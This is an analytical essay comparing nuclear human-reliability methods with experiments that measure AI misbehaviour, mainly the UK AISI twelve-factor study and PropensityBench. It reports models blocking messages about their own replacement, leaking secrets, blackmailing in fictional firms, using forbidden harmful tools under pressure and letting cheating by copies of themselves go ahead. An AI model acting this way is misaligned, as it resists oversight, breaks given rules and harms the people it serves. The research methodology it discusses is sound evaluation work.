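where the sum covers every combination of context and wrong action. In practice, teams usually fold recovery into the second term. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a misleading context arises in 1% of cases and crews then fail half the time, while in the other 99% they fail once in 1,000. The total is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.006. Five sixths of the failures come from the 1% of cases with the misleading context. An analyst who doubled the ordinary slip rate would raise the total by only a sixth.

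An AI model's unconditional misbehaviour rate is calculated with the same sum. Testers who rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves are doing a search much like ATHEANA's, but they seldom estimate how often the context occurs. Nuclear analysts can take the probability of the plant conditions from the risk assessment.

Experts estimate the probability of a wrong action. They first agree on what the scenario is and practise thinking of probabilities as a number of failures in a given number of trials. Each expert then estimates seven points on a curve, from the lowest chance of failure (an effective crew in the best circumstances) to the highest (a poor crew in the worst). The experts compare curves and argue until they agree on one. Dawson reports the estimates for one action, closing off a stuck-open steam valve within 30 minutes. The table shows four of the seven points.

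| | Best case (1st percentile) | Median | 75th percentile | Worst case (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Expert 2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Expert 3 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Expert 4 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Agreed | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The medians differ by a factor of four, which is modest for this field, but the agreed curve runs from 0.004 to 0.9. Joining all seven agreed points with straight lines gives an average failure probability of about 0.17, more than three times the median. Nearly three quarters of that average comes from the worst quarter of circumstances, where experts find the curve hardest to judge. Dawson notes that people have trouble assessing the extremes of a range consistently.

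Experts who are asked about a whole situation can allow for interactions between factors. As Dawson points out, time pressure may hardly affect a crew in a situation it practises often, yet a generic multiplier would still raise the estimate. But nobody can check the experts' judgement against a table, and another panel might well give different numbers. Dawson recommends a database of nuclear error data and better documentation. In 1999 the NRC's advisory committee complained that the advantages of ATHEANA over simpler methods were not clear from its application to a fire.

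### Base rates and weights in IDHEAS

The NRC's commissioners had asked for either a single method or guidance on when to use each method, and IDHEAS was part of the staff's response. Xing and colleagues also wanted to cover work that older methods neglected, such as setting up portable equipment outside the control room. The agency's existing plant models often use the same average error probability for an action in different accidents, according to NRC slides on the change to IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing events and plant conditions.

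An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA divides a task into five mental functions: detecting a cue, understanding the situation, deciding, acting, and coordinating with other teams. Each function the task requires has its own base error probability. Three factors determine this probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. For a decision, familiarity contributes 0.01 if the crew has trained for the scenario but rarely encounters it, 0.1 if the scenario is unfamiliar, and 0.3 if it is as rare as the Fukushima accident.

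The analyst combines the three contributions as the chance that at least one of three independent causes produces a failure:

base = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>familiarity</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>information</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>complexity</sub>).

If nothing is wrong on any of the three, the base is at its minimum, which Xing and colleagues set at 0.001 for understanding, deciding and coordinating, and 0.0001 for detecting and acting.

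The other 17 factors, which include noise, staffing, training and fatigue, have weights. A weight is the error rate with a bad condition divided by the error rate without it. The error probability for one function is then

base × [1 + (*w*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − 1) + …] / *R*,

where *R* is a recovery factor. It is 1 unless the analyst can show that the crew would have a specific opportunity to notice and correct the error. Xing and colleagues give no standard values above 1, and they warn that much of the underlying data already reflects people checking their own or each other's work.

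Suppose the base error probability for a decision is 0.01 and three conditions have weights of 5, 3 and 2. Starting from 1 and adding the amount by which each weight exceeds 1 gives 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8, so the error probability is 0.08. Multiplying the weights would give 30, and an error probability of 0.30. The analyst repeats the calculation for each function and then finds the chance that at least one fails.

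Analysts separately calculate the chance that the crew works correctly but runs out of time. In one example, the crew typically needs 20 minutes and has 30, with some variation in both. The chance of running out of time is 0.0029 if both times follow a lognormal distribution, but 0.025 if the time available follows a Weibull distribution instead. Treating the available time as exactly 30 minutes gives 0.00013. An analyst with good estimates of the typical times can therefore still be far off if they are wrong about how those times vary.

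### What the data consist of

Most of the figures come from *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra. They sorted published error rates into 27 tables, one for each of the 20 factors and seven for other topics, such as dependence and the combined effects of factors. The sources include plant operations, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

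This is a much broader basis than SPAR-H's entries from THERP, but the weights still depend heavily on judgement. The staff trusted error records from nuclear plants most and laboratory experiments on students least, and they filled gaps in the data with interpolation and engineering judgement. Some weights are placeholders. A weight of 1.1 means that the literature describes a harmful effect but gives no numbers. A weight of 1.2 means that there are numbers, but the staff could not convert them into error rates. An analyst who mistakes these for measured increases of 10% and 20% could dismiss a factor that nobody has properly measured.

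Some of the "data" are expert estimates. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that uses language models to help analysts find base error probabilities, reproduces several rows of the tables. One row, for operators who dismiss critical information during an emergency, gives an error probability of 0.0016 if they have formed no inappropriate bias and 0.25, more than 150 times as high, if they have. Both numbers are expert judgements. In IDHEAS-ECA, the base error probability for a failure of understanding by a crew with a mistaken picture of the situation is 0.026, about a tenth of the 0.25 estimate. Three Mile Island was a case of this kind, so the choice between 0.026 and 0.25 matters for the accidents that ATHEANA's developers had in mind.

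### Adding or multiplying

Adding and multiplying give the same result when only one condition is present. The results diverge as more conditions apply, but the gap is large only if the weights are large.

| Weights | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 30 | 8 |
| 1.3, 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.5 |

A condition with a weight of 5 adds four times the base error rate if analysts add the effects of conditions, regardless of what other conditions are present, but makes the existing error rate five times as high if they multiply. Whether two conditions count as interacting also depends on this choice. Suppose a crew's error rate is 1% normally, 3% with noise and 5% with fatigue. An analyst who adds expects 7% with both, while one who multiplies expects 15%, so only the first would call a measured 15% an interaction.

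Addition works badly for safeguards. If two safeguards each cut errors to a tenth, adding their effects gives 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8 times the original error rate, which is impossible because a rate can't be negative. Xing and colleagues avoid this by treating good conditions as the absence of bad ones, or as an opportunity for recovery.

Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) examined the basis for the IDHEAS formula in a review for the NRC, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*. They interviewed eight people who had developed or studied such methods. The interviewees generally knew of no strong mathematical reason to multiply and described it as a convention, which the review traces to THERP. Some also liked that multiplying gives higher and therefore more cautious estimates.

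For an AI developer who starts from a provocative scenario, though, multiplication gives the less cautious estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 24% of runs with all three of the conditions above present. Dividing by 30, the product of the factors, gives 0.8% for a context without those conditions, while dividing by 8 gives 3%.

Baweja and colleagues read the published work as favouring adding the effects of factors over multiplying them. They cite reviews of studies on combined stresses such as heat and noise, which rarely found that two conditions together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. They also cite two studies in which ability and conscientiousness contributed to job performance with no sign of an interaction. A 2020 paper by Liu and Liu and a 2015 review by NRC staff directly addressed whether the combined effect of several factors is multiplicative or additive.

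This is not settled. Many of the studies covered only one or two factors, so they are weak evidence about what happens with five. Some measured general performance, and two conditions that each lower a test score by ten points could combine quite differently in their effect on a rare failure. The two rules also predict nearly the same thing when effects are mild, as the last row of the table shows, so an experiment would need a great many trials to distinguish them. One developer of a nuclear version of HEART reported cases in which several factors together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Baweja and colleagues found no systematic experiments that vary three factors at a time, and suggest running them.

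They found just as little support for dividing factors into three that set the base and 17 that modify it, since no other method they reviewed does this. Addition can also produce probabilities above 1. Baweja and colleagues simulated 3,671 cases for each mental function, using its three most severe weights. In their detailed results, the share of values above 1 ranged from 2% for coordination between teams to 86% for understanding, though their main text gives a range of about 1% to nearly 50%. The highest value was 48. They recommend passing the result through an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, much as SPAR-H's correction formula does.

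### When one factor brings another with it

Adding factors, like multiplying them, can count the same effect twice. SPAR-H analysts risk this when a shortage of time also causes stress. Suppose a shortage of time triples the error rate, by a factor of 1.5 because people can check less and a factor of 2 because they become stressed. The analyst can use 3 for the shortage of time, or 1.5 × 2 for its two effects. Using 3 for time and another 2 for stress gives 6, twice the true effect. Adding each factor's increase to the baseline (1 + 2 + 1) gives 4, which is closer but still too high.

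Factors can also overlap because their definitions do. IDHEAS-ECA treats having several strategies to choose from as a form of task complexity, and it treats the need for judgement as a fault in the procedure. A procedure that leaves the crew to choose a strategy seems to fit both. Xing and colleagues tell analysts to assess the three base factors first and not to count the same difficulty again under the other 17.

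Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, tried to separate these two kinds of overlap. She reorganised the factors into a hierarchy with as little overlap in their definitions as possible, so that any remaining pattern in the data would reflect real connections between the conditions. She then used records of events at nuclear plants to find which factors tend to occur together, and built a Bayesian network from the results. She identified "error contexts", combinations of factors that raise the chance of error more than the factors would separately. These resemble ATHEANA's contexts, except that Groth looked for them statistically instead of asking a team to imagine them. Because the data were limited, she stresses the procedure over the particular models.

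The effect on a multiplier can be large. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) uses correlations that other researchers found in trouble reports from Korean plants. The correlation was 0.65 between available time and stress, and 0.59 between stress and complexity. In SPAR-H, high complexity has a multiplier of 5. Takao and colleagues reasoned that if complex situations are usually stressful too, some of that fivefold increase is due to stress. Their calculation splits it into 2.59 for complexity and 1.93 for the stress that typically comes with it (2.59 × 1.93 ≈ 5).

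By the same reasoning, the multiplier for extreme stress falls from 5 to 2.59. For a highly complex and extremely stressful task, SPAR-H's combined multiplier is 25. With the reduced values it is 6.7, which is even lower than the 9 that adding the original weights would give.

Takao and colleagues' corrections assume that the original multipliers came from a large body of data in which stress and complexity occurred together. This is hard to defend for SPAR-H, whose developers mostly chose single entries from THERP, where the entry for stress was already meant to represent stress alone. The correlations also have a weakness, because trouble reports cover only occasions when something went wrong. An investigator who sees that a crew was short of time may also be more likely to record that it was stressed.

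AI testers can avoid much of this difficulty because they can choose the conditions of each run, which plant analysts cannot do with real emergencies. They can give a model a deadline in half the runs and a threat of shutdown in a separately chosen half, so that the two are uncorrelated by design, and then compare the runs that have both with the runs that have one or neither.

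## The UK AI Security Institute's experiment with twelve context factors

Järviniemi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on 23 models in 11 test environments, for a total of 628,653 runs. In each run they set 12 factors at random and independently of each other, then estimated how much each factor changes the odds of misbehaviour. Their study is the closest AI counterpart to SPAR-H's table of multipliers, and its figures come from counted runs instead of expert judgement.

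### The criticism that prompted the study

The study responds to a critique from within the same institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wrote down the most impressive signs they saw, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

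Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes and often lacks hypotheses and control conditions. They also argue that it has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that it describes models as having beliefs and intentions when the results don't justify this. In one study, for example, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but models that follow instructions would also be expected to do it.

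Summerfield and colleagues illustrate their point about theory with a model that has been told to recommend one dessert but has also read that another is better. Nobody is alarmed if it wavers between them, but the same wavering is treated as evidence that AI resists shutdown when the model has been told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down. They make a related complaint about Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models in fictional companies. The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a less contrived situation.

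The papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticise include an earlier one by Järviniemi. In it, a model at a fictional car company wrote flattering comments on request, and did not mention this when an auditor later asked about unethical requests. The paper called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have thought the request was unethical.

The new study follows much of their advice. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their questions in advance and built comparisons into every environment. They also call acts that violate norms or human intentions "unsanctioned behaviour", because "misaligned" would imply that the model's values caused the acts. Summerfield helped to shape the project and Luettgau advised on the statistics, so the two papers are not independent.

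### Why measure effects and not rates?

If testers rewrite a scenario until a model interferes with its own shutdown, the model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may have no such tendency and do almost anything after enough rewriting. The rate of interference in that scenario could be the same in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore prefer to vary whether the model is under threat and see how much its behaviour changes.

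In their second example, a developer changes the training and the new model interferes with shutdown less often. The training may have weakened the model's tendency to preserve itself, or its tendency to interfere with anything people have set up. The two explanations lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. Testers could tell the explanations apart by comparing runs in which interference would change the outcome with runs in which it would not.

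These are good reasons for someone who wants to know why a model misbehaves. A developer who wants a misbehaviour rate for a specific context needs both the effects and a baseline rate to apply them to.

### Six scenarios in eleven versions

The 11 environments come from six base scenarios. The researchers adapted three of the environments from Anthropic's scenarios, with the model as a company's email assistant. In three others, the model decides which workplace messages a chief executive sees, and misbehaves if it suppresses a message that proposes to discontinue it or to cancel its improvements or wider use. In the other five, the model is a spam filter, a security analyst (in two versions), a reviewer of other copies of itself, and an assistant whose user wants to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips.

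Each environment has its own definition of misbehaviour, and the researchers used another model, GPT-5, to check each run against it. They refined GPT-5's instructions until its classifications rarely differed from their own.

The researchers call six of the factors *strategic* because these should matter to an agent that works out which actions serve its goals. The table lists them first.

| Factor | What varies | Effect on misbehaviour |
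|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the model has a stated goal | Raises the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5 |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's aims clash with the model's | Raises the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5 |
| Threat | Replacement, a milder threat, or none | Raises the odds on average, less consistently |
| Oversight | Whether someone will review the model's actions | Small and inconsistent |
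| Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Small and inconsistent |
| Privacy of reasoning | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent than for goals |
| Instruction against misbehaviour | From encouraging creativity to a detailed ban | Large, usually as expected |
| Independence | From "You Can Just Do Things" to deferring to people | Large, usually as expected |
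| Reasoning instruction | How the model should think about its task | Smaller, usually as expected |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material there is | Differs between developers |
| Date | Eight dates from July 2024 to April 2026 | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label under which the model writes its reasoning | Very small |

The researchers could not vary every factor in every scenario. For example, the scenario in which the model reviews copies of itself has neither goal instructions nor goal conflicts.

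The researchers also made some values of a factor more likely than others. To see more misbehaviour, they included a goal conflict in 75% of runs, a threat of replacement in 50%, and an instruction not to misbehave in only 15%. Models misbehaved in 132,669 runs, or 21% of the total. This percentage depends on those choices and on how many runs each model and environment received, so it does not estimate the misbehaviour rate in any real context.

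### The regression

Järviniemi and colleagues used *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating how several factors together affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For one model in one environment, the probability of misbehaviour is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub> − … − *c*<sub>12</sub>)).

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. The baseline, *b*, is specific to the model and the environment. Each *c* belongs to one factor and depends on that factor's value in the run, so the *c* for goal conflict differs between runs with and without a conflict.

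The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds = exp(*b*) × exp(*c*<sub>1</sub>) × exp(*c*<sub>2</sub>) × … × exp(*c*<sub>12</sub>).

Adding to the exponent multiplies the odds, so this is SPAR-H's correction formula with exp(*b*) in place of the nominal odds. If *c* is 0.405 higher with a goal conflict than without one, the odds ratio for the conflict is exp(0.405), or about 1.5.

At invented baseline odds of 1 to 99, the probability of misbehaviour is 1%. A goal instruction and a goal conflict, each with an odds ratio of 1.5, together multiply the odds by 2.25 and raise the probability to 2.2%. At baseline odds of 1 to 1, the same two factors raise the probability from 50% to 69%.

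The researchers fitted the regression with Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data come in. The starting range for *b* was centred on −3, a probability of about 5%, and was wide enough to include probabilities from about 0.01% to 95%. The starting range for each *c* was centred on no effect, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the odds would change by less than a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

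When the researchers pool their data, they give each pairing of model and environment its own baseline, *b*, and use the same values for all other parameters. Pooling all the data would therefore require 253 baselines (23 × 11), whereas SPAR-H has two, one for diagnosis and one for action.

SPAR-H also defines a nominal level for each factor, at which the multiplier is 1, but the regression has no such level. For most factors, the researchers report each value's effect relative to the average of the values they tested, some of which were deliberately provocative. An AI developer who wanted a nominal rate would first have to decide which values count as ordinary.

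### Goals and instructions matter most

UK AISI estimates that goal instructions and goal conflicts each have an effect of roughly a factor of 1.5, depending on how capable the models are. The other large effects came from instructions not to act against people's wishes and instructions on whether to act alone or consult someone.

To check whether the effects were consistent, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 pairings. For goal instructions and goal conflicts, 92% of the clear effects went in the direction the researchers had expected. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to one model or scenario, but the percentage excludes every pairing in which the effect was too small to detect. In 74 pairings there was no misbehaviour, so those could not show an effect in either direction.

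Oversight had a clear effect less often, and the direction of its effect was less consistent. This is surprising given research on human reliability, where Jeremy Williams found that people's compliance depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. The efficacy of the action also had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions.

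The evidence is limited because a goal conflict often took up several paragraphs, while efficacy could depend on a detail such as a meeting in the user's calendar. The researchers also do not know whether the models noticed these details or drew the intended conclusion from them. A factor that a model overlooks will seem to have no effect.

Irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, with almost no effect on Google's and mixed results for OpenAI's. The average effect across all four developers would be close to zero, which would be wrong for at least Anthropic's and Meta's models. A table of multipliers for AI might therefore need separate columns for different model families.

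The researchers also estimated how much of the explained variation in behaviour comes from strategic factors. They measured how much the fit improved, compared with baselines alone, when they added the strategic factors (*A*), the other six (*B*) or all twelve (*C*). The strategic share is then

(*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*.

If the improvements were 60, 50 and 100, the share would be 55%. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and on average it was slightly over half. UK AISI acknowledges that the split is somewhat arbitrary, since choosing different factors could have changed it. The split hardly matters for adjusting a rate to context, because a developer has to allow for a missing instruction as much as for a missing threat.

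An odds ratio of 1.5 is small compared with many multipliers for human error. SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by 50 when procedures are missing, and HEART by up to 17 for an unfamiliar situation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50% of runs of a scenario with both a goal instruction and a goal conflict. Removing both divides the odds by 2.25, which lowers the estimate to 31%. A starting rate of 96% would fall to 91%. If a developer expects misbehaviour to be rare in ordinary use, something other than these two factors must account for most of the difference.

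### The baselines differ far more than the effects

The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved in four of the environments, averaged over all values of the factors. In the first column, the model is the email assistant in an environment the researchers label "alert". In the second, it has the same job and misbehaves if it leaks intellectual property. In the third, it misbehaves if it doesn't send the email about computer chips. In the fourth, it compiles a security review and misbehaves if it fails to flag an incorrect automated decision.

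| Model | Alert | Leak | Chip email | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 0% | 59% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 89% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 37% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 44% | 0.3% | 9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 3,180 of 3,590 runs in the alert environment, or odds of 7.8 to 1, and in none of 1,448 runs in the leak environment. The leak result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 480. The odds are therefore at least 3,700 times higher in the alert environment, a gap that would take about 20 factors, each with an odds ratio of 1.5, to produce. The 12 listed factors can't account for it, because the researchers varied all of them in both environments and drew their values in the same way.

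A model's misbehaviour rates in other environments are a poor guide to its baseline in a new one. GPT-4.1 misbehaved much more often in the leak environment than in the alert environment, while Haiku 4.5 did the reverse and Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved about equally in both. Combining one figure for how badly a model behaves with another for how tempting a scenario is would not reproduce this pattern, because the baseline depends on the particular combination of model and scenario.

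Part of the gap for Haiku 4.5 may come from the definition of misbehaviour. In one published transcript, Haiku 4.5 faces an alert about a security incident, concludes that it is in a test and refuses to take part. That run counted as misbehaviour because the model didn't pass the incident on to a human. In an environment where the misbehaviour is leaking a secret, the same refusal would count as good behaviour. Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in more than 80% of the leak runs that the researchers checked, so refusals could have a large effect on its figures.

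The effect of an instruction is hard to estimate when a model almost never or almost always misbehaves. *From 8B to Frontier* later tested 22 models under five sets of instructions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models misbehaved in 0 to 1% of runs under every set, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 took the lethal option in a fictional murder scenario in 100% of runs. A multiplier for oversight would have to be estimated from models and scenarios with rates in between, and a developer would have to assume that it also holds for a model that never misbehaves in the test.

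### How well the twelve factors fit

No formula could predict every run, because a model can respond differently to the same situation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation was predictable in principle. They took some combinations of conditions from the main experiment and ran each 29 more times to get its misbehaviour rate. A perfect formula would predict these rates, and the regression's score is its improvement in prediction as a share of the improvement a perfect formula would achieve.

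For the few pairings the Institute checked, a regression with additional factors specific to each environment reached about half on average, and the figure was often much lower with the 12 factors alone. The additional factors included which of eight goals the model had, whether a security alert read like melodrama, and how serious an incident had to be before the model should report it. The last two had large effects, while rewording the user's request made almost no difference.

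These figures are rough estimates, and one came out above 100%, which is impossible. In another case the fit was probably poor because the transcripts the model had to review were chosen at random, and some selections led to far more misbehaviour than others. Human reliability analysis has a similar problem, since two tasks with identical ratings on SPAR-H's eight factors can still differ in some detail that matters more than any of those factors.

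Some of the unexplained half may come from interactions between factors. The regression multiplies the odds by the same number for a goal conflict whether or not the model is told to consult people, so it will fit less well if that instruction cancels most of the conflict's effect.

The researchers tested few interactions between factors. They checked whether efficacy had a larger effect when the model had a goal, when nobody was overseeing it or when it had particular instructions on how to reason, and found no significant interactions. They did not test more because estimates of interactions are less certain than those of single factors, and because many interactions would probably average out across models and environments. They also expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects.

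Interactions between factors can reasonably be ignored when describing 23 models at once, because they average out, but this doesn't help a developer who has one model and one context. The published data would allow more tests of interactions, since the factors varied independently and 12 factors make 66 pairs, but some combinations are rare. The strictest instruction against misbehaviour appeared in 5% of runs and the absence of a goal conflict in 25%, so only about one run in 80 had both.

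### The email about computer chips

The researchers found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict. The effects were largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and much of this came from the environment with the chip email.

In that environment, Marcus, a company director, asks the model to email a colleague and object to a planned purchase. The colleague will place the order the next morning. Without a goal conflict, the three Claude models almost always sent the email. When there was a goal conflict, they often asked Marcus for confirmation first, which counted as misbehaviour because they had not sent the email. Sonnet 4.5 did not send it in 53% of all runs.

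In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 reasons at length about the cost to the company and whether Marcus has a hidden motive. It then tells him its concerns and asks whether to go ahead. Many employers would want an assistant to do this. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that the large effect may have a benign explanation, since a sharper conflict is a better reason to check with the user.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the four environments in which the misbehaviour was most open to dispute, including this one. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, while most other effects stayed about the same. The trend towards greater sensitivity is therefore weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. A single number for goal conflict also can't describe every environment, since the effect was very large in one and much smaller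 in most others.

In another of the four scenarios, the model reviews transcripts from copies of itself for signs of cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended going ahead despite the cheating in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. Many models had failed to read all the transcripts, so a high rate there may reflect carelessness or lack of ability rather than propensity. In a different scenario, Claude Opus 4 dismissed a message criticising it on the grounds that the chief executive would see the message anyway, although its instructions explained that dismissed messages are hidden from him. The researchers can't tell whether the model was confused or making an excuse. Analysts of human error would want to record such cases separately as lapses, mistakes or violations, because different conditions make each more likely.

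For some models, nearly all the evidence comes from one or two environments. All 678 cases of misbehaviour by GPT-5 were in the security review, and all 532 by Opus 4.5 were in the alert and chip environments. Any estimate of how GPT-5 responds to instructions therefore reflects only its behaviour in the security review.

### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite their environments to see enough misbehaviour, sometimes trying around a dozen changes. This puts the results at risk of *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it.

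Suppose, using invented figures, that testers write 20 versions of a scenario with a threat to the model and run each one 50 times. The true misbehaviour rate is 2% in every version. By luck alone, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version produces three or more cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 6% or higher. The testers keep that version, remove the threat and run it another 50 times. They should expect one case even if the threat has no effect, and may wrongly conclude that the threat had tripled the rate.

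Running the chosen version again with the threat would show whether luck had raised its measured rate, but it would not remove a second bias. The testers kept the changes that worked alongside the threat, and some of them may work only with it. Removing the threat would then lower the rate even if a different story, with its own set of changes, would have worked just as well.

To limit this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and looked for changes that raised the average rate. This improves on tuning a single provocative version. But they drew the combinations from the main experiment's unequal distribution, in which three runs out of four had a goal conflict. They therefore learned more about what worked with a conflict than without one, which could exaggerate the effect of goal conflict. They acknowledge this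 bias but don't consider it a major limitation.

The bias would also push the results towards what the researchers expected, so the 92% figure partly depends on it. A developer who repeats the experiment could reduce the bias by giving all the values of a factor equal weight while rewriting the scenarios, but would then see less misbehaviour.

### From six scenarios to a seventh

The precautions against circular analysis make it more likely that the effects are real in these environments, but do not show that the effects are the same in ordinary use. The researchers doubt that they are, partly because the models sometimes suspected they were being tested.

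The small number of scenarios adds a statistical problem. More than 600,000 runs can give a precise average effect for goal conflict across these scenarios, but applying that effect to a new context also requires knowing how much it varies from one scenario to another. The experiment has only six scenarios, and only four of them vary goal conflict. The pooled regression assumes that the effect is the same in every scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a better method would treat each scenario's effect as one draw from a range of possible effects, but say they would need many more scenarios to get precise answers from it.

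The researchers found it hard to write more scenarios because each one needed room for all 12 factors, and each factor had to make sense in the story and vary without disturbing the others. They suggest relaxing these requirements and having language models generate and analyse environments that are less uniform and take less work to make. They also suggest studying milder and more ambiguous behaviour, which is common enough to measure without so much rewriting.

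A blog post by a member of the team, *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, proposes judging such work by how well it predicts behaviour in environments not used in the analysis. This would be the counterpart of the Halden study, in which analysts had to commit to their predictions before they saw what the crews did. Researchers could start with the published data, estimating the effects from five of the scenarios and using them to predict behaviour in the sixth. They might correctly predict from the odds ratios which conditions make misbehaviour more likely there, but they could not predict how often it happens, because the regression has no baseline for a scenario until someone has run it.

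## Pressure, tools and peers in three experiments on AI agents

The twelve-factor study averaged each effect over many models and scenarios, and most of the effects were modest. Three other experiments on AI agents changed fewer conditions at a time, and some of those changes multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by 40 or more. But the same condition often affected models very differently, and a few effects changed direction.

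### A safe tool that never works

In *PropensityBench*, researchers from Scale AI, the University of Maryland and elsewhere gave 12 models a task and two tools for completing it. The safe tool always returns an error attributed to a backend system, so that the model won't keep trying different inputs. The other tool works but is forbidden, and the model's instructions name it and describe the harm it would do. The tasks concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources.

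The model first has up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives 12 messages, each more insistent than the last and from increasingly senior people, with up to 12 turns after each. A model that gives up gets the next message. The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or gets through all 12 messages without using it.

Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: lack of time, financial loss, scarce resources, threats to the agent, the prospect of more power, and weaker oversight. Combining these with 979 scenarios gives 5,874 tasks. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away.

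The table shows how often seven of the models had used the forbidden tool by each stage. The middle two columns are calculated from the published shares of failures at each level of pressure.

| Model | No pressure | After 1 message | After 4 messages | After 12 messages | Odds ratio, none to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 9% | 12% | 15.8% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 7% | 11% | 12.2% | 3.7 |
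| o3 | 2.2% | 6% | 9% | 10.5% | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 11% | 14% | 22.9% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 58% | 77% | 79.0% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 14% | 22% | 46.1% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 31% | 71% | 77.8% | 91 |

All 12 models broke the rule more often under pressure. They understood the rule, since they answered no in over 99% of cases when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the tool.

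A fixed multiplier for pressure would fit these results badly. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B all started between 3.6% and 4.9% but ended between 12% and 78%. THERP's multiplier of 5 for a skilled worker under severe stress would give about 20% for each model, which is roughly right for Qwen but far too low for GPT-4o and Gemini.

The curves also differ in shape. After four of the 12 messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached about 90% of its total rise and GPT-4o only about 40%. An analyst using HEART would therefore need a different share of the maximum effect for each model.

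The kind of pressure mattered less. The average rate across models ranged from 42.8% for the prospect of power to 49.0% for financial loss, with time shortage at 46.4%. These averages don't suggest that time shortage needs a special multiplier like HEART's 11. Individual models did have weak points. Weaker oversight had the largest effect on GPT-4o (55.2%) and the smallest on o3 (8.5%).

### Pressure or repetition?

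The final score counts a run as a failure if the model uses the forbidden tool at any point, so a model under more pressure has also had more chances to fail. Suppose that a model has a 4.7% chance of using the tool in each round, whatever the messages contain. Over 13 rounds, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.953<sup>13</sup> = 46.5%.

GPT-4o's actual figures were 4.7% without pressure and 46.1% after all 12 messages, so repetition alone could have produced its total. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, half its actual rate, so something must have made the model more likely to fail as the run went on.

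Repeated chances to fail do not fully explain GPT-4o's results either. It first used the forbidden tool after the first message in about 10% of runs, at least twice as many as before any message. If its chance of failure in each scenario had stayed constant, that number would have fallen, because the scenarios where it was most likely to fail would already have dropped out. But the first message is also the mildest, so being asked again may matter more than what the message contains. A comparison with 12 neutral reminders would show whether it does.

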